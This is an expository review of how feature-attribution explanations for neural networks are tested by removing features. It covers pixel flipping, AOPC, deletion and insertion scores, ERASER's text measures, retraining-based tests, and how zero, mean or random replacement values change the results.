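# Testing feature-attribution explanations by removing features: replacement values and the case for retraining

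## What feature attributions claim and why they are tested by removing features

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input contributed to it. Features are the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence, or the columns of a table. Engineers use attribution scores to find faults in a model, and doctors or loan officers may use them to decide whether to trust a prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the scores, and different methods often rank the features of the same input differently. A common way to check a ranking is to remove the highest-ranked features and measure how the model's output changes.

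When an image classifier labels a photograph "horse", an attribution for that label assigns a number to every pixel, usually shown as a heatmap with high scores in red. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well, so comparing their accuracy did not reveal how much their attributions differed. The high scores for a neural network lay along the outline of the horse, while those for a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model, lay mostly on a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures.

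Attribution can also be applied to text, with words in place of pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a model to sort questions by the type of answer they require, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. One question asked whether Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish. The model correctly predicted a yes/no answer, but the attribution showed the word "charles" acting as a trigger for that prediction, which is an undesirable rule.

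An attribution is therefore a factual claim about a model, one that can be false and whose consequences can be checked. If the Fisher vector classifier relies on the copyright tag, then removing the tag from the test pictures should greatly reduce that classifier's accuracy on horses without changing the neural network's predictions. Montavon and colleagues draw this inference, which describes a removal test.

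### Where the scores come from

The plain gradient is the simplest method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. A pixel's attribution is the absolute value of its rate.

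This goes wrong where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a model with a single feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by measuring contributions against a reference input $x'$, an "empty" input that stands for the absence of any signal (many papers call it a baseline). For images they use a black picture, and for text a string of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. The method moves in a straight line from the reference input to the real one and accumulates the gradient along the way:

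$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, with $x'=0$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. They also depend on the reference input $x'$. If it is black, a black pixel always scores zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

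*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network. Many networks consist largely of units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and the ordinary gradient calculation stops at any unit that output zero for the image being explained. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative signal arriving from the layers above, so only influences that increase the output get through. The maps are sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a true gradient.

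Three further methods deal with noise. The gradient of a deep network can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, and plain gradient maps tend to be speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposes adding random noise to many copies of the image, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) notes that this variant is the default in the released code but never appeared in the original paper. VarGrad, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

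These seemingly minor variations can reverse a ranking. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 in half the noisy copies and −3 in the other half. SmoothGrad gives it 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 9. VarGrad equals SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of SmoothGrad, so the two are nearly equal wherever the average gradient is close to zero. All three procedures can also use Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, instead of the plain gradient, to score each noisy copy.

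*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes its scores from deeper inside the network, at the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurred. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and discards the negative values. The resulting heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for some common networks, but it is specific to a class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog.

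Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every such method makes assumptions, and that which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. That may well be right about the definitions. But whether a particular classifier's output depends on a copyright tag, which is what a person looking for such a tag wants to know, is a question about the classifier.

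### Why nobody can look up the answer

An image classifier is easy to grade because people have labelled the photographs, but we have no similar set of correct answers for attributions. As Hooker and colleagues observe, if we knew which features mattered to the model, we would not need to estimate their importance.

Most of the literature on testing starts from the reasons human judgement fails as a substitute. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. Authors often conflate the two. People can judge plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. With the Fisher vector classifier,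 people would have found a heatmap that highlighted the horse far more convincing than one that highlighted the copyright tag, even though the classifier relied on the tag.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make when judging heatmaps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without access to the model or its training data, and some of the pictures were strikingly similar. A map can trace a bird clearly just because the bird has edges. An ugly map may also be faithful. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the pixels scattered across a speckled map might be central to the network's decision. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, describe a heatmap that covers the whole of a handwritten 3. It looks reasonable but doesn't show why the network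 chose 3 over 8 or 9.

Human annotations are not much better than opinion for judging explanations. Counting the high-scoring pixels inside a box drawn around the object is a poor test because models also use context, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Measuring whether explanations make people better at their jobs doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning.

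They add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. The practical question is how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input, which a numerical score answers better than a pass-or-fail test.

### Taking features away

A removal test doesn't require human judgment about the features. The tester ranks them by attribution score, removes some, runs the model, records its output, and repeats with more features removed. If the attribution is good, removing the most relevant features first should make the model's score fall quickly, a property researchers call selectivity. Removing the least relevant features first should change the score little until late in the process, because the features removed early have little effect on it.

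Removing enough features makes any model fail, so a steep drop in performance means little without a comparison. The usual control is to remove features in random order. An attribution that does no better than this control gives no useful information about which features matter most, even if its heatmaps look good.

Testing attributions by removing features assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. It fails when more than one feature carries the same information. If a medical report names the disease twice, deleting either mention alone may not change the model's prediction, even though the model used both.

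A more serious problem comes from how pixels are removed. Most networks need a value for every pixel, so the tester has to replace the old value with something else, such as black, the average colour, random noise or a blur. The resulting image, for example a photograph with black patches, is probably unlike anything in the training set. Machine learning normally assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. When they don't, which is called distribution shift, a model can behave erratically.

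A fall in the score after a feature is removed has two possible causes. Suppose that blacking out the horse's head takes the score for "horse" from 0.9 to 0.2. The network may have been using the head as evidence, or a large black shape in the middle of a field may be so unlike anything in training that the network's output no longer means much. The drop is 0.7 either way. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. They could find no empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution, so they gave up on such tests and derived a method from mathematical axioms instead.

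Comparing against a random ranking doesn't remove the difficulty, because random removal alters the image differently. It leaves a fine speckle, while removal guided by a Grad-CAM map takes out a solid blob, and there is no reason to expect a network to tolerate both equally well.

### Four responses

Researchers have responded in four ways, and much of the disagreement is over which model the test ought to be about.

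Some researchers accept the shift and test the trained model without retraining it. The attribution explains this model, and the model's response to a blacked-out patch is a fact about it, even if the image looks odd. Montavon and colleagues describe the standard procedure this way, and concede that its result depends partly on how the tester removes the features.

Hooker and colleagues think this concedes too much. They argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), therefore removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test images and trains a new model on the modified training images. Because the new model has seen black patches during training, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that information was lost. However, the model being tested is no longer the one that the attribution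 explained.

Another remedy is to keep the original model and make the altered input look real. Montavon and colleagues advise testers to keep the image as close as possible to genuine data. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, mention using a generative model to fill the removed region with plausible content instead of the grey patch used in earlier tests. How much this helps depends on what the generator adds. A generator that can complete a horse from its hindquarters may restore the evidence the test removed.

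The last response is to train the model from the start on inputs with features removed at random. Inputs with missing features then resemble its training data, so researchers can use the same model to test every attribution without retraining for each ranking. This requires control over the training, which someone given an already trained classifier does not have.

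## The case for testing the trained model as it stands

An engineer who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "horse" is asking about that classifier, with its current weights. Evidence about another model doesn't answer the question, even if that model has the same design and was trained on nearly the same pictures. Those who test the trained model as it stands therefore accept odd-looking inputs rather than test a different model.

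### Pixel flipping

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed an early removal test together with the attribution method they wanted to check. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, begins with the class score at the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

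$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. In this basic form the pixel scores add up to the class score, and pixels that count against the class get negative scores.

Bach and colleagues tested the scores on images of handwritten digits. Every pixel in these images is either black or white, so "removing" a pixel can mean switching it to the other value. When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, the network's output for the true digit fell quickly, and at some point its output for a different digit became the highest. The output for the true digit fell much more slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were close to zero.

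Bach and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction. They computed an attribution for a digit the network had not predicted, then flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against it, 1% of the image at a time. The image gradually turned into a plausible example of that digit, for a person as well as for the network. This is good evidence that the scores carried information about what the network responds to. But the test depends on the images having only two pixel values, so that flipped pixels still make something that looks like a digit. A pixel in a colour photograph has no obvious opposite, and Bach and colleagues offered pixel flipping only as a starting point.

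### From a curve to a number

Montavon and colleagues measure selectivity numerically. The tester records the model's score, removes the feature with the highest attribution score, and repeats until no features remain. The tester then calculates the area under the curve of recorded scores and averages it over many inputs. A smaller area means better selectivity. The same procedure works for text if the tester sets the numerical code of each removed word to zero.

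For example, two attributions might rank the four patches of an image differently. The network gives "horse" a score of 0.9 for the intact image and 0.1 with all four patches removed.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Attribution B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

Both curves start and end at the same height, because both attributions eventually remove everything, but they differ in how soon they fall. Attribution A's curve has the lower mean height, used here as the area under the curve, so A has better selectivity.

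Samek and colleagues measure the area on the other side of the line, between the curve and the starting score. They call it the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

In this formula, $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, most relevant first, and $L$ is the number of removals. The angle brackets stand for an average over all images. In the example, attribution A loses 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which averages 0.56. Attribution B averages 0.36. Each result is 0.9 minus the mean height, so the two measures rank attributions in the same order if they use the same removal steps.

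That proviso matters because studies stop at different points. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that testers usually work through the whole image, though some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Suppose one attribution gives the curve 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and another gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1. A tester would prefer the first attribution if they stopped after one patch, but the second if they continued to the end.

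### Three image datasets

Samek and colleagues applied the measure to photographs. They divided each picture into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the first 100 regions in each ranking, about 15.7% of the image, with values drawn at random from a uniform distribution. They repeated the process ten times to average out chance. The random filling follows from their definition of relevance, under which a region is highly relevant if replacing its contents in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score, so any single fixed replacement would test something narrower.

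The experiment used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which is mostly pictures of objects, and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. It used one existing network for the objects and another for the scenes, both unchanged. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area over the curve on all three collections. Deconvolution, an older method that, like Guided Backpropagation, discards negative signals on the way back through the network, came second. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than a random ranking.

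All five authors had also helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which raises the worry that their test favours it. They point out that the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks regions by relevance, regardless of how the method passes relevance back. They add that the way the networks had been trained slightly disfavoured their method, and that they chose not to retrain because they wanted to use other people's classifiers unmodified. The top methods ranked in the same order for two networks and three datasets, which supports the result.

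Their explanation of the SUN397 result is that the scene network had learned from MIT Places and the SUN397 pictures lay further from that training data, so the gradients described the network's behaviour in a region where it had not trained properly. That seems plausible, but it also raises a problem for the test. A photograph with a hundred squares of random noise also lies far from the training data, and the test measures the network's behaviour on such photographs.

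### Taking pixels away and putting them back

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) splits the test into two scores. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, most relevant first, and a low value is good. The insertion score is the area under the curve as pixels are restored in the same order to an image that starts without them. A high value is good because the probability should rise early.

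Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement values for insertion and deletion. They started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the picture because the first region restored to a plain canvas has a sharp outline, and the classifier may label an oval region as a balloon. For deletion, they found that blurring small regions had little effect, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings, so they set the pixels to a constant. They write that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This is an awkward aim for a test of faithfulness, since a classifier can be fooled without losing any evidence.

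The paper's attribution method, also called RISE, hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the class probability stayed high. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE's lead is notable because it needs no access to the network's internals, but a method that works by hiding pixels has a natural advantage in a test that hides pixels.

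Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, prove that inserting the most relevant features first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first, as long as the replacement value is the same. For example, if an image is divided into four patches, restoring the highest-ranked patch to an empty image gives the same picture as deleting the three lowest-ranked patches from the full image.

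Deletion and insertion can still favour different heatmaps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion because the early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. This argument is reasonable for the early steps, but a full deletion curve also ends at a blank image.

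### Removing words

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures for a rationale, meaning a set of words that an explanation picks out as the basis of a prediction. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the full text $x$, and $r$ for the rationale:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

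Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability when the highlighted words (the rationale) are removed, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, and it should be low. The name is slightly confusing because a lower score means the rationale is more sufficient. If a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, 0.3 without the rationale and 0.85 with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05.

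Sufficiency and comprehensiveness together distinguish cases that a single number would combine. In the medical report that names the disease twice, for example, a rationale containing one mention could have perfect sufficiency, because one mention is enough for the diagnosis, and a comprehensiveness of zero, because the other mention remains when the first is removed.

An attribution scores every word instead of choosing a set, so DeYoung and colleagues follow Samek and colleagues in taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results. They also report the same measures for random scores. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random scores, 0.142 for gradients, and 0.187 for LIME, which hides parts of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets.

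Attention weights, which a network uses to decide how much of each word to pass on, did less well. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, their sufficiency was 0.583, against 0.487 for random scores. Lower is better, so the words with the most attention supported the prediction less well than randomly chosen words. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that these are the best possible measures, and they regard how best to measure faithfulness as an open question.

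### Checking the sizes of the scores

All these tests use only the order of the features, so an attribution that scores two words at 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same result as one that scores them at 0.99 and 0.01. Other tests on the unchanged model compare the scores themselves with changes in the output. One such test, sensitivity-n (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*), checks whether the scores of the removed features add up to the resulting change in output.

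Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out alongside the text measures, makes the same kind of comparison over many random alterations:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

The vector $\phi$ holds the attribution scores and $I$ is the alteration, so $\phi^\top I$ is the change in output that the attribution predicts. If the predicted fall is 0.5 and the actual fall is 0.6, that alteration contributes a squared error of 0.01 to the average.

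Redundant features also cause trouble when testing the original model. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is present. Removing one changes nothing, so each should score 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so the scores should add up to 1. No pair of scores can satisfy both conditions. Shanklin and colleagues also show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Choosing to test the original model therefore leaves open what the explanation is supposed to predict about it.

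### Cost, and a condition

Testing the model without retraining it has a strong practical advantage because it takes less computation. A removal curve for an input with $N$ features takes about $N$ runs of the model, and the tester needs attributions only for some test inputs. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that retraining requires attributions for the training, validation and test data, followed by many passes through the altered training set. This extra computation is significant, since Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation for two configurations of their experiment even without retraining.

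The tester also doesn't need the training data, which people who work with a finished model often lack. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* applied pixel flipping to a chest X-ray model using 70 examinations, setting single pixels to zero when testing Grad-CAM and whole segments when testing LIME.

Montavon and colleagues advise keeping altered images close to natural data so that the network keeps working reliably throughout the test. Their own demonstration, which blackens patches of 4 by 4 pixels, fits badly with that advice, and replacing pixels with random noise fits even worse. A black patch may do little harm to an image of a handwritten digit if the background is already black, but it adds a new object to a photograph of a horse.

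Recent results suggest that the problem remains. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compares attribution methods for the network VGG16. On selectivity, where lower is better, a random ranking scored 3.57 and beat Integrated Gradients, which scored 4.84. On the paper's pixel-flipping measures, where higher is better, Integrated Gradients beat the random ranking. Whether Integrated Gradients beats chance therefore depends on which of two nearly identical tests is used. Perhaps scattered random removals disrupted the network more than removing the pixels it relied on, but we can't tell from the selectivity score.

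### Searching for the best removal order

Since a removal curve depends only on the order of the features, a researcher can skip attribution and search for the order with the best score. Wang and Wang did this by cutting each image into 49 square patches and using simulated annealing, a search that repeatedly tries swapping two patches in the order. It accepts swaps that improve the score and, mostly early on, some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck.

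Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. On a coarser grid of 16 patches, examining every possible set of removed patches at each step gave a limit that no order could beat, and the search almost reached it.

The removal orders that Wang and Wang found by search scored much higher than those from attribution methods. Their score was the area under the curve when the least relevant patches are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first, so larger is better. On a ResNet-18 network with removed patches set to zero, their search scored 31.69. Grad-CAM scored 16.24, the best of eight attribution methods, and Integrated Gradients scored 10.28.

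This gap could mean that existing attributions are poor, or that high scores on the test can reflect something other than faithfulness. Wang and Wang found signs of the second problem in orders optimised for removing the most relevant patches first. With small patches, the corresponding heatmaps looked like noise. The prediction also fell quickly when they reversed such an order and started with the patches it ranked last, so those patches were not unimportant, and the search had instead found an efficient way to disrupt the image. Orders optimised for removing the least relevant patches first did much better when tested in the opposite direction.

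They therefore advise testers to remove patches instead of single pixels, and to use the least-relevant-first order, or the difference between the two orders, rather than most relevant first alone. They also advise testers to decide beforehand whether they care about the class probability or the raw score from which the network computes it, because the best order for one is not the best for the other.

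Researchers disagree about whether an optimised order is itself a good explanation. Wang and Wang think it is useful, because a doctor who sees a highlighted area knows that masking it will change the prediction. Cai and colleagues read the same experiment as a warning, because maximising the change in a prediction is a different aim from reflecting how the model behaves. They seem to be right when small patches are removed, most relevant first. Their objection is weaker when large patches are removed, least relevant first, because it is probably much harder to keep the model confidently predicting "horse" with a few patches that contain no evidence of a horse.

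Some attribution methods search against the score to some extent, so a defender of the tests can't assume that the gap does no harm when comparing them. RISE and LIME build their attributions from the model's responses to hidden features. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* goes further and adds the insertion and deletion scores to the model's training objective. A high score is weaker evidence when the test was used in training than when it was kept separate.

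### Comparing one model with another

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, which would hold even if removing features caused no distribution shift. They consider two linear models, each with four features that all equal 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct attributions for such models are their weights, so both models can have perfect explanations.

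Removing the first model's features in the correct order lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average, leaving out the starting point, is 0.75. The same procedure lowers the second model's output by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. The second model's explanation looks more faithful only because that model's output is concentrated in fewer features.

The best possible score also depends on how the model combines features. If the model needs both of two features, removing either one eliminates their joint contribution, but if either is enough, the tester must remove both to have any effect. In two further examples that differ only in this respect, the best possible scores are 0.925 and 0.6.

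Real language models vary just as much. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and about 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared such scores across models, and think those studies' conclusions may be misleading. The objection also applies to a suggestion by Samek and colleagues. They saw the area over the curve rise with a network's accuracy during training and proposed it as a sign of how well the network performs, though only for comparing networks of the same design. Edin and colleagues hold that scores need correcting before comparison even when two training runs differ only in their random starting values.

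Their correction finds the lowest and highest scores that any removal order can achieve for a given model and input, and places the attribution between them:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both linear models now score 1. Long texts have too many possible orders to try them all, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step. When they kept five, a text of 100 features took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and a text of 512 took about ten minutes. For models trained on a collection of news articles, they had to keep a thousand orders at each step.

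Across twelve language models and five datasets, the correction often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model. On the news articles, the rank correlation between corrected and uncorrected comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Someone choosing an attribution method for one finished model can therefore usually skip the correction, and this is also when testing the model as it stands makes the most sense.

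The correction also has the problem that Wang and Wang exposed. Its upper limit is the score of the best removal order the search can find, and they produced this kind of order for images. If that order scores well partly because it corrupts the input, a score of 1 means agreement with a ranking that few people would want as an explanation, and a lower score may mean only that the ranking being tested does not benefit from the same weakness.

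## How zero, mean, random and deleted replacements change the result

The replacement value can decide the result of a removal test even when the model is simple and fully understood. For example, the model $f(a,b) = 3a + b$ outputs 7 for the input $a=1$, $b=4$. If the tester replaces removed features with zero, removing $a$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $b$ lowers it by 4, so $b$ ranks as more important. If the tester instead uses the training averages, which are 0 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, removing $a$ still lowers the output by 3 but removing $b$ lowers it by only 1, so $a$ ranks as more important. Distribution shift doesn't cause this reversal, because the model applies the same linear formula to every input.

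Both testers are right, but they have measured different things. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

so the result always describes how far the feature departs from the replacement value. Suppose the model scores loan applications. Someone who wants to know how this applicant's 7 points add up should use zero, which gives 3 points from $a$ and 4 from $b$. The average applicant scores 3, and someone who wants to know why this one scored 4 points more should use the means, which give 3 of those points to $a$ and 1 to $b$.

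The tester can also draw the replacement at random from the feature's values in the training data. If $b$ is 1 for half of the applicants and 5 for the other half, a single draw lowers the output by 3 or raises it by 1. The average is a fall of 1, the same as with the mean, but individual results vary, so the tester has to repeat the draw many times.

Random draws and means agree on average only because the model is linear. If instead the model is $f(a) = a^2$, where $a$ is 1 in half of the data and −1 in the other half, the output at $a=1$ is 1. Replacing $a$ with its mean, 0, lowers the output to 0, which makes the feature look essential. A random draw from the data gives 1 or −1 and leaves the output at 1, which makes the feature look irrelevant. Random draws are more suitable here, because 0 never occurs in the data and every value that does occur gives the same output. They are also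 problematic when features depend on one another, and researchers disagree about whether a draw should take account of the features that remain. Uniform noise, which Samek and colleagues used on photographs, differs from drawing from the data because it makes every colour equally likely, however rare that colour is in real pictures.

### Why zero can mean black or grey

For images, "setting pixels to zero" is ambiguous because most networks receive normalised values. An image file stores brightness on a scale that starts at 0 for black. Normalisation subtracts the average brightness of the training data from each pixel and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.25, a black pixel becomes −1.8, and a normalised value of zero corresponds to a brightness of 0.45, a medium grey. Writing zeros before normalisation therefore produces black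 patches, while writing them afterwards produces patches of the average colour. Kakati and Puhan (2026) use this equivalence in *MambaLIFT*, defining their mean-colour replacement as zero in the normalised input.

Replacing pixels with black or grey removes little information when they are already close to that colour. In a night photograph of a black horse, blacking out the horse hardly changes the pixel values, so $x_i - r_i$ is close to zero and the score barely moves, however much the network relied on the horse's outline. Blacking out a white fence behind the horse changes the pixel values a great deal. Grey has the same weakness in a photograph taken in fog.

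If Integrated Gradients misses a black ball because its reference input is black, a test that replaces pixels with black can't detect the error. Replacing the ball leaves the picture unchanged, so the attribution appears correct in ranking the ball last.

### When the reference input matches the replacement value

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'$ is the reference input. The fall in output during the test is the same expression with the replacement value $r$ in place of $x'$. If the reference input equals the replacement value, the scores predict every measured change and the ranking is perfect. In the loan example, a reference input of zero gives scores of 3 and 4, which rank the features correctly if the test replaces them with zero but incorrectly if it replaces them with means.

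*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that for a linear model, scoring each feature by its weight times its value always makes the output fall fastest in a removal test, while scoring it by the weight alone may not. The paper concludes that removal tests are fair only to attributions meant to divide the output among the features, and not to plain gradients, which measure sensitivity. But the advantage of weight times value depends on replacing features with zero. When the loan applicant's features are replaced with the means of 0 and 3, the weights alone (3 and 1) give the correct order, and weight times value (3 and 4) gives the wrong one. So a tester can favor either kind of attribution by changing the replacement value.

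In a deep network, a match between the replacement value and the method's reference input predicts the score much less well. Kakati and Puhan tested attributions for VMamba, a recent image network that processes a picture as long sequences, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their score is the gap between the areas for the two removal orders, so higher is better. They replaced pixels with the mean colour. On the smaller of two networks, Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 when its reference input was also the mean colour, but 2.54 when they averaged its results over four reference inputs of random noise. On the larger network, the scores were 0.49 and 2.68.

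The mean-colour reference lost, so the match between reference and replacement value did not decide the outcome. One likely reason it lost is that the test removes a tenth of the pixels at each step, and a deep network's response to so many changes at once is not the sum of its responses to each. Averaging over several references may also help because each noise image has different blind spots. The choice of reference still matters. When Kakati and Puhan switched their attribution method from a mean-colour reference to a black one, the two rankings of the same pixels correlated at only 0.11. A tester who compares methods should therefore report the reference input and the replacement value separately, and try more than one combination.

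### Noise, solid colours and segment means

Replacing pixels with random noise avoids singling out one value, as a solid colour does, but it doesn't fix the most obvious fault of removal tests on images. Wang and Wang ran pixel flipping on ImageNet photographs with zeros and then with random noise as replacements, comparing six attribution methods with a random ranking. They describe the same pattern for both. Early in the test, removing pixels in random order lowered the score surprisingly fast compared with following an attribution. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution, which pick out isolated pixels much as a random ranking does, beat Grad-CAM and the other two methods.

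To separate the effect of scattering from the effect of location, one experiment removed a random selection of the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the score faster than removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order or in a fully random order. Both the location and the scattering of the removed pixels therefore contribute to the fall, and replacing them with noise instead of zeros does not change the scattering.

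Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, compared eight ways to fill hidden image regions: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each region, and the region's own mean colour. They divided 100 ImageNet photographs into between 5 and 40 regions of similar pixels, hid a growing number of regions, and repeated each step with 20 random selections. At each step they measured the squared change in the network's probability for its original answer.

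Seven of the eight replacement strategies had similar effects. The eighth, filling each region with its own mean colour, changed the prediction least, and the gap grew as the regions became smaller. Small regions tend to have a nearly uniform colour, so filling one with its average alters very little. In one photograph of an Eskimo dog, the network gave the correct breed a probability of 83%. When each region but one was filled with its own mean colour, the probability was still 77%, compared with 9% when those regions were filled with black. LIME fills hidden regions with their mean colour, so many people use this replacement without choosing it.

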